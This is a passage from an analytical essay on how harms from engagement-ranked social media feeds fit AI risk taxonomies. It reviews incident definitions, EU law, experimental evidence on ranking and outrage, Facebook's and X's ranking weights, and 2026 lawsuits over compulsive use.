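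The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar class, systemic risks, which it defines as risks resulting from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI. Its two examples are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, neither of which requires a fault or a malicious user. However, the report covers only general-purpose systems, so it excludes the ranking model behind an ordinary feed, which does a single job.

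The nearest equivalent in the report is the AI companion, a chatbot designed for emotionally engaging conversation. The report cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. It describes these effects as unintended but discusses them under manipulation, in its chapter on malicious use, and covers companions again under systemic risks. The report warns that its categories overlap, but anyone who counted only the systemic risks would miss some harms that nobody intended.

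The contents of the classes have also changed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version of the first edition, listed bias under malfunctions, and privacy and the environment under systemic risks, each with its own heading. None of them has its own heading in the 2026 edition, which concentrates on emerging risks. A health score that caused sicker patients to be passed over would have clearly belonged under bias in 2024, at least if it came from a general-purpose system, but it has no obvious place in the 2026 edition.

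### Definitions that start from the result

Incident definitions usually begin with the harm. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

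Because "use" stands beside "malfunction", this definition covers harm without a fault. Perset and Aranda's notes make it broader still:

- Harm to health includes psychological harm, so a feed that made people ill with anxiety could qualify.
- Financial loss counts as harm to property. The Starbucks baristas' lost pay might therefore count, as might the higher prices that customers pay when pricing programs learn to keep them up.
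- Incidents can arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, which also suits the pricing programs.

The EU's AI Act uses narrower wording. It defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly causes serious harm, such as a death or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition does not mention "use", and the Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended". Read strictly, neither description covers a system that performs exactly as planned.

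Suppose a perfectly accurate gunshot detector sends officers to a shooting, and someone who called about a different emergency dies while waiting for them. This is an incident under the OECD definition, because the use of the system indirectly led to a death. It probably isn't one under the draft guidance, because the detector's performance did not deviate from its specification.

The health score is less clear, because it met its design specification but not the ideal one. The Commission gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses an illness. The health score affected patients in a similar way, but it was not wrong as a prediction of cost. Other examples suggest a broad reading. One is a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, which could be doing exactly what its makers trained it to do.

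The EU's regulation on medical devices has clearer wording. As the Commission notes, it defines an incident to include "any undesirable side-effect", but that definition does not apply to the AI Act. The Commission could still change the draft's wording. According to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies had until 7 November 2025 to comment. In any case, the draft's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and an ordinary social media feed is not normally one.

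Classifying harms by their results works only if someone notices those results. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They expect some diffuse harms to surface only if the people affected report them. They also leave open how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people. For example, a feed that makes millions of users slightly angrier could count as one incident, millions of incidents or none.

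### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year. The assessment covers risks that stem from the "design or functioning" of their services, or from how people use them. The risks include illegal content and actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommendation systems affect these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing how those systems rank content.

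This duty under the Digital Services Act applies whether or not a company wanted the harm or its software has a fault. Critch and Russell's scheme gives an advantage to companies that avoid studying their feeds, but the Act removes it by making the failure to study them a breach.

The European Commission has used these powers against addictive design. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made that commitment binding.

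The Commission opened a broader case against TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings in February 2026. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' well-being. TikTok rejected the findings, which companies can contest before the Commission makes a final decision.

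The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not ranking.

### Where the harm arises

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another way of organising harms in 2023, as part of a framework for evaluating generative AI. It has three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its systemic effects on society. With false information, for example, researchers can test how often a model produces it, whether users believe it, and whether public trust in information declines. *Whose Risks Count?*, the study of 1,901 incidents, codes each incident by these layers.

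Weidinger and colleagues designed the layers for generative AI, but the layers also separate some older cases that look alike when sorted by intent. Testers can find the health score's bias at the capability layer if they compare its output with medical need instead of cost. At Starbucks the forecasts could be accurate, and the harm appeared only when people had to live by the schedules. The callers who waited longer for the police in Chicago had never interacted with ShotSpotter, so that harm belongs to the systemic layer. Hoffmann's category of integration harm could include all three.

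The layers help locate harm, but they do not identify who should act on it. A feed can involve all three layers at once. It predicts which posts will provoke replies, users who see those posts may become angrier, and political debate may become more hostile. If the ranking model causes the hostility, changing the ranking may be the best way to reduce it, even though the harm is systemic.

### Remedies and responsibility

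Critics of these approaches can argue that the harm alone does not show which remedy is needed. Suppose a hospital's scoring program leaves a sick patient without extra help. A hacker may have altered the score, a bug may have deleted part of the patient's record, or the designers may have trained the program to predict cost. The harm is the same each time, but the hospital needs better security in the first case, a software repair in the second and a new training target in the third. Shah and colleagues group risks by their causes for this reason.

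The choice of label can also obscure who is responsible. In a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, wrote that people can call a product failure an accident and still blame someone, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural" sounds more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company could welcome that label for harms from its feed, especially if it had ignored warnings from its own staff.

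One reply is that investigators can establish the cause after the result has triggered a report. The AI Act works this way for the incidents it covers. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that learns of a serious incident normally has 15 days to report it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hide the cause.

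Incident databases can also use several taxonomies together to record both the cause of an incident and the harm it did. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because such definitions determine who has to do what.

Explaining a harm structurally doesn't have to excuse anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want legislatures, regulators and courts to change companies' incentives, including through legal liability. In the Uber case, a court could hold the company liable for switching off emergency braking, and the prospect of paying damages would give its competitors a reason to leave theirs on.

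The objection to sorting harms by intent is stronger for deciding how to fix a system than for deciding how severely to punish the company or whether to trust it to make the fix. If a ranking rule spreads outrage, changing the rule should reduce the outrage whether the company wanted it, tolerated it or never noticed it. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to assess and reduce risks whatever they intended, but the Commission can fine a platform for a breach only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

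Regulators who set intent aside still have to establish cause, which can be difficult. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies associate heavy use of AI companions with greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on social health. People who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more, so some of the heaviest users may have been lonely before they started.

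## Does ranking by engagement cause the outrage?

All four views assume that the system produced the harm. For a social media feed, that assumption combines three claims: ranking by engagement shows people more hostile posts, seeing those posts makes people dislike their political opponents more, and ranking changes what people post. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed could fill with insults without changing anyone's opinions.

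### How a feed scores posts

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published much of its ranking code that March. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it works. When a user opens the "For You" page, the software gathers about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows and the rest from other accounts. A simple model narrows these down. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

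score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company chose to give that action. In 2023 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. In August 2026 X published new values, which lowered the weight of a reply to 5.

The table scores three invented posts for one user, counting only these three actions and changing only the weight on replies.

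| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if replies count 13.5 | Score if replies count 5 | Score if replies count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photograph | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.245 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Guide to a new tax rule | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.235 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Insult to the user's party | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

With the 2023 weights, the insult scores (0.5 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.04) = 0.58, more than twice the photograph's score, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. The insult still ranks first if a reply has a weight of 5, but ranks last if the weight is 1, and the order changes at about 2.3. The formula has no term for hostility, and the insult ranks first only because the user is likely to argue with it. X's full formula covers more actions, including negative feedback, which could lower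 an insult's rank.

It is sensible to value replies because writing one takes more effort than clicking a button. Li and Gao, who treat replies as a sign of thoughtful engagement, compared posts from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility websites and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. A high weight on replies might therefore help both reliable sources and insults, because the formula counts replies the same way whether they are part of a discussion or a quarrel.

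Other platforms measure engagement differently, so findings about X may not apply to them. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

### Hostile posts in ranked and unranked feeds

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension for Milli and colleagues' audit. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which a feed in date order would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

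Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets.

Users' stated preferences do not fully explain the anger in Twitter's ranked feed. For each tweet, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants rated the ranked feed's tweets very slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, and it was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. The third feed was less hostile mainly because it left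 out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit captured each feed at a single point in time. The date-order feed also reflected past ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them. Only the ranked feed could include posts from strangers. The audit therefore measured the effect of Twitter's whole system and cannot show how much of the anger came from the weights.

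Epstein and colleagues looked more closely at replies. They collected both the "For You" and the "Following" feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), participants also completed a survey covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. Posts from accounts participants followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts X was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

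404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions. People used replies to engage with posts that conflicted with their values. An action this rare can still strongly influence the score. If X was still using its 2023 weights, and all the other interactions were likes or reposts, replies would have made up between half and two-thirds of the weighted total.

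Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which users argue with a post and X shows them more posts like it. Their study was observational, so they did not test the loop by changing anyone's feed or the weight X gives replies. The loop is plausible, and X's former head of product has said that angry replies led to more such posts. But the mismatch was greater for Democrats, which might mean that Democrats argue more or that X has more right-wing content. A post can also conflict with someone's values without being hostile.

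An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, gives firmer evidence of cause. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned each person an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms, a feed in date order, or one that reduced the influence of extreme users.

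Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that, compared with date order, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. If 5 in 100 posts expressed outrage in date order, about 7 would do so in the engagement feed before the election and 9 after. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election.

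Because the researchers wrote the algorithms and assigned them at random, they could attribute the difference to the ranking. But they tested an imitation of a commercial feed, on a network whose users lean left.

Earlier evidence from Facebook and Instagram is mixed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users to date-order feeds during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, which suggests that the normal ranking had been promoting it. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which the normal ranking had apparently been holding back.

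Research on YouTube is another reason not to generalise too quickly. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other websites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to ever more extreme channels.

### How a minority can lead the ranking

A ranking that counts engagement gives the most influence to people who engage the most. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In the study, 432 Americans gave their views on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they saw ten articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They chose one to read and said whether they would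 like or share it on social media.

About 50% of people on the strong left and 47% on the strong right would have liked or shared the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

The researchers then recruited 1,534 people for a second experiment in which each person's choices changed the ranking that later participants saw. In one version, all participants had the same list and each click earned an article one point. In the other, a like or share earned 100 extra points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists.

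The extra points magnify differences in how often people engage. Suppose 100 people on the strong left each click on an article, and 50 of them also like or share it. They contribute 5,100 points. If 100 centrists each click on it but only 35 like or share it, they contribute 3,600. The more active group has about 40% more influence over the ranking, although both groups are the same size and click equally often.

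In the second version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side. Clicks on centrist articles fell by roughly 15–20%. According to the researchers, the most active participants pushed extreme articles up the list, where people with milder views saw and clicked on them.

The experiment cannot distinguish the effect of rewarding likes and shares from that of the separate lists, because the second version introduced both. In simulations that varied them independently, each made reading more extreme and more polarised, and the separate lists had the stronger effect. "Extreme" here also refers to the outlet's politics, and an article from an extreme outlet may be civil.

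The results on Bluesky fit this explanation. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in that experiment engaged with toxic posts, or with posts that were moral, emotional or about their own group. If so few people respond to such posts, a small group's responses can determine what everyone else sees.

A similar imbalance can arise without an algorithm that predicts engagement. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a simple network in which language models acted as users who could post, repost and follow one another. The network still divided into partisan groups, a few accounts gained most of the influence, and polarised accounts became more prominent. Larooij and Törnberg suspect a feedback loop in which people repost whatever provokes them, and those reposts bring new followers to the accounts that provoked them.

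Language models may not behave like human users, so the simulation shows only that this could happen. If the simulation is right, switching off engagement ranking would leave some of the problem in place. But ranking can still make the problem worse. On Bluesky, people with the engagement feed saw more outrage than people with the date-order feed on the same network.

There is strong evidence that engagement ranking shows people more hostile or outraged posts on Twitter and Bluesky. The Facebook result on uncivil content is consistent with this, but these studies provide little evidence about other platforms.

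### Changes in how people feel

Milli and colleagues also asked participants how each political tweet made them feel about their opponents. Tweets from the ranked feed made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. This was an immediate reaction to a single tweet, and it may have faded within minutes.

Researchers who want to measure something more lasting usually study affective polarisation, which means dislike of people in the opposing party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. A browser extension used a language model to check political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

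After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feeds of some participants and added flagged posts to the feeds of others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. In all, 1,256 people completed the experiment in the summer of 2024.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to three or more years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree shift runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

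People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer flagged posts, and more while using the feed with extra flagged posts. These differences no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, at least for a week. It gives less direct evidence about engagement ranking, because the researchers moved posts according to their content and did not change X's scoring rule. Flagged posts drew no more engagement than milder political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. In this sample, a rule that rewards engagement might therefore have promoted politics more than hostility.

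The size of the effect also cannot be used to calculate what a given change in X's weights would do. One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts and the other saw 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. If the effect were proportional to the number of hostile posts, the first group's feelings would have changed about four times as much as the second's.

Guess and colleagues' experiment tested the ranking more directly, because it replaced Facebook's and Instagram's own algorithms with date order. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers had expected this change to reduce polarisation on political issues. People spent much less time on both platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over about three months.

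That result, often cited as evidence that algorithms are not to blame, has at least two weaknesses. Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, so the study did not compare the date-order feed with Facebook's usual algorithm. The participants had also used ranked feeds before the experiment began, so any effect on them might already have happened.

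Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) examined the second problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by studying people who had already been using one feed or the other. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to the algorithmic feed or the date-order feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the date-order feed.

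Switching from date order to the algorithm moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with date order. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with date order. People who turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it, so they still see those accounts' posts in their date-order feed. Guess and colleagues' participants may have done the same, in which case their unchanged attitudes do not show that Facebook's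 algorithm had never affected them.

The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen date order before the experiment differed from those who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but people who look for the date-order setting may also react differently to what they read.

The study's result on polarisation is more relevant to outrage. Switching the algorithm on or off had almost no effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (−0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations). X's algorithm seems to have changed some people's views on Trump and Ukraine without making them dislike the other party more.

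Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings within a week, but they targeted hostile posts and left most of the feed alone. Switching between X's two feeds changes many things. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, entertainment accounts supplied 51.6% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 42.4% of those in date order, while news organisations supplied 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the date-order feed. The algorithmic feed may have shown people more political activists as well as more football and film clips, with little overall effect on how they felt about their opponents.

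In the Bluesky experiment, participants with the engagement feed perceived more hostility to the other party among people in their network than participants with the date-order feed did. They also misjudged how acceptable other people found toxic posts, although Northwestern University and Kellogg Insight disagree on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Such mistakes could do harm even if people's own opinions have not changed. For example, a person who wrongly believes that everyone else is furious may avoid talking about politics.

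Hostile posts can therefore make people colder towards their opponents, at least briefly. Experiments that switched the whole algorithm on or off have not shown that engagement ranking has this effect, so they don't support the claim that it makes Americans hate each other. There is good evidence, though, that feeds show people more outrage.

### Changes in what people post

Ranking could also do harm by changing what people write. If hostile posts reach a bigger audience, people may learn to write more of them, which would also affect readers who never use a ranked feed.

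*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies, with 7,295 participants in total, on a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled the feed with political posts that were moral, emotional or favourable to the reader's own group. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, and those who did were more inclined to post similar content themselves. The studies measured intentions on a simulated network, which may not carry over to a real one.

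Field experiments have found little sign that feed ranking changes behaviour. On Bluesky, the engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared over eight weeks. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in how many posts or replies people wrote. An early version of their paper also reported no significant effect on time spent on X or on likes, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

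These experiments are badly suited to detecting an effect on what people post, because they changed what a few people read but barely changed writers' incentives. Suppose a politician has 10 million followers, and researchers move 2,000 of them to a date-order feed. Engagement ranking still boosts the politician's insulting posts for the other 99.98% of followers, so the experiment gives the politician almost no reason to stop writing them.

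The experiments may also have missed the people who matter most. The researchers recruited ordinary users, few of whom engage with toxic posts. Activists and media companies that depend on reaching a large audience have more reason to study which posts do well, and may need months or years to adapt.

Comparisons between feeds would miss part of the harm if writers have already adapted to ranking by engagement. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm can change which posts people produce, and those posts appear in date-order feeds too. Suppose 10% of posts would be hostile if no platform had ever ranked by engagement, but years of ranking have raised the share to 15%. A date-order feed now shows 15% and a ranked feed 20%. An audit comparing the two would find a difference of 5 percentage points, although ranking raised the hostile share of the ranked feed by 10 points.

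The same reasoning does not show that writers have adapted, because an audit would also find 5 points if ranking had never changed what anyone wrote. To test whether they have, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole community and follow its most active accounts for a long time. A platform could do this by introducing a new ranking in some regions before others, provided that most people's readers live in the same region as they do. For now, the claim that engagement ranking makes people post more hostile content is plausible, but it has the weakest support of the three.

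## Did the companies know?

Outside researchers have to infer the effects of engagement ranking from audits and experiments. The companies can see much more, and what they saw helps show whether the outrage was an unforeseen side effect or one they accepted. Applying Critch and Russell's distinction between "worse than expected" and "willful indifference" requires the same evidence. For Facebook, much of that evidence comes from leaked documents.

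### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2016 Facebook let users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each of these reactions as five likes. Posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's warning, at that stage only a prediction, that the change could give users a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

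In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared that users would eventually leave.

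Facebook measured its success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A quarrel that produced four significant comments therefore earned as many points as 120 likes, before multipliers adjusted for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

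Facebook had done some research to support its weights. KEYT reports that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. That finding supports the multipliers better than it supports valuing a comment at 30 times a like.

The change worked by the company's main measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, many users said in Facebook's surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse.

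In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive content was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people supposedly say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. But a team of Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, describing "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content" such as politics and news.

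In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

These reports are also evidence that ranking changes what people post, and they come from professional communicators, whom the field experiments largely missed. But they are the parties' own accounts, and a party that had become nastier for other reasons might have preferred to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics and society. The rise occurred over 15 months, following clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017 that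 could explain much of it.

### What Facebook changed and what it refused

Also in April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook's data scientists later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, lowering this boost for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

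Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the change be extended to other content. She told colleagues in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then, Zuckerberg, who had the most power over the ranking, had heard about the problem and a possible remedy.

Stepanov's memo partly shows how much engagement a company would give up to reduce a harm it did not want, a question raised by the principle of double effect. Facebook accepted the change for health and civic posts, and was making changes in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Zuckerberg would not extend it to the whole feed if doing so would materially reduce interactions. Facebook had presented these interactions as good for users' well-being, so a manager who trusted the measure could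 have thought that lowering it would hurt users too. That defence was weak by 2020, because Facebook's own researchers had been reporting problems with the measure since 2018.

Facebook later reduced some of the weights. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that a reaction was worth between zero and two points by September 2020. According to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, the company eventually cut the value of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement. In August 2021, about 16 months after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

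Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and said some of them had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook's data scientists had made a much narrower accusation, that the ranking rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such problems. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together but did not understand how the change might backfire. His explanation is plausible for January 2018 but much less so for April 2020.

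### X's reply predictor

In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded publicly to the study by Epstein and colleagues, which had linked replies to posts that conflicted with users' values. According to 404 Media, he wrote that X's algorithm no longer favoured replies in the way the study described. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", and that the company was "aware that angry replies were causing" users to see more of it. In July, X had given the predictor a 15-fold boost for posts by friends. Bier said this reduced ragebait to roughly a tenth of its previous level.

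Among the invented posts used earlier to illustrate X's formula, the wedding photograph scored 0.16 and the insult 0.24 with a reply weight of 5. If the boost multiplies the part of the score that comes from replies, the photograph would score 0.86 when posted by a friend, well above the 0.24 of a stranger's insult. But a friend's insult would score 3.04, so the change helps only to the extent that ragebait comes from strangers.

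Bier had been in charge of the product and had an interest in presenting the problem as solved. In the quoted statement, he did not define ragebait or give figures for the claimed reduction. His admission that X knew about the problem is more credible because it does not flatter the company. But he did not say when X found out, so it is unclear whether the company changed the ranking soon afterward or accepted the effect for years first.

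### The trials over compulsive use

In two trials that ended in March 2026, American juries considered what social media companies knew. The cases concerned compulsive use and harm to young people, so the verdicts do not establish whether any company knew that its feed spread outrage.

The state of New Mexico brought the first case, against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. On 24 March the jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. The jurors found that Meta had damaged children's mental health knowingly, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, according to Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

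The Los Angeles jury gave its verdict the next day, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence by Meta and YouTube to be a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

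A company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a danger it should have known of, even if it did not know. The negligence finding is therefore closer to Beer's "They should have known" than to a finding that the companies did know. The punitive damages suggest something worse than carelessness, since California law reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

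Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll because Section 230 of a 1996 law shields companies from liability for what their users post. Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it was not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

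In August a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and introduce new protections for children in the state, including a limit of 90 hours' use a month for under-18s. He likened Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. The comparison fits a side effect that a company accepts, because a factory owner is almost certain to notice the smoke even though producing it is not the aim. Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that it would harm Meta to restrict its features but not its competitors'. Meta said it would appeal.

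Two later trials ended in settlements:

- In Oakland, California, a trial examined whether Meta had hidden or downplayed harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Meta ended it on 26 August by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, which settled claims by 47 states, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify.
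- In Los Angeles, two teenagers claimed that social media had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Their lawyers announced a settlement with Snap, the owner of Snapchat, on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Snap's chief executive had also been due to testify, as Bell (2026), in *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*, notes.

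These settlements are poor evidence of what the companies knew. A company can settle because it fears what a trial would reveal or because a trial is expensive and unpredictable.

### Whether the verdicts punish editorial choices

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that a platform's design cannot be separated from its content. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, so the harm depends on the content. Every website that hosts users' posts has to decide how to present them. Masnick argues that if courts treat those decisions as product design, Section 230 will give websites, including small forums, almost no protection. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls these choices "publishers'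 editorial decisions".

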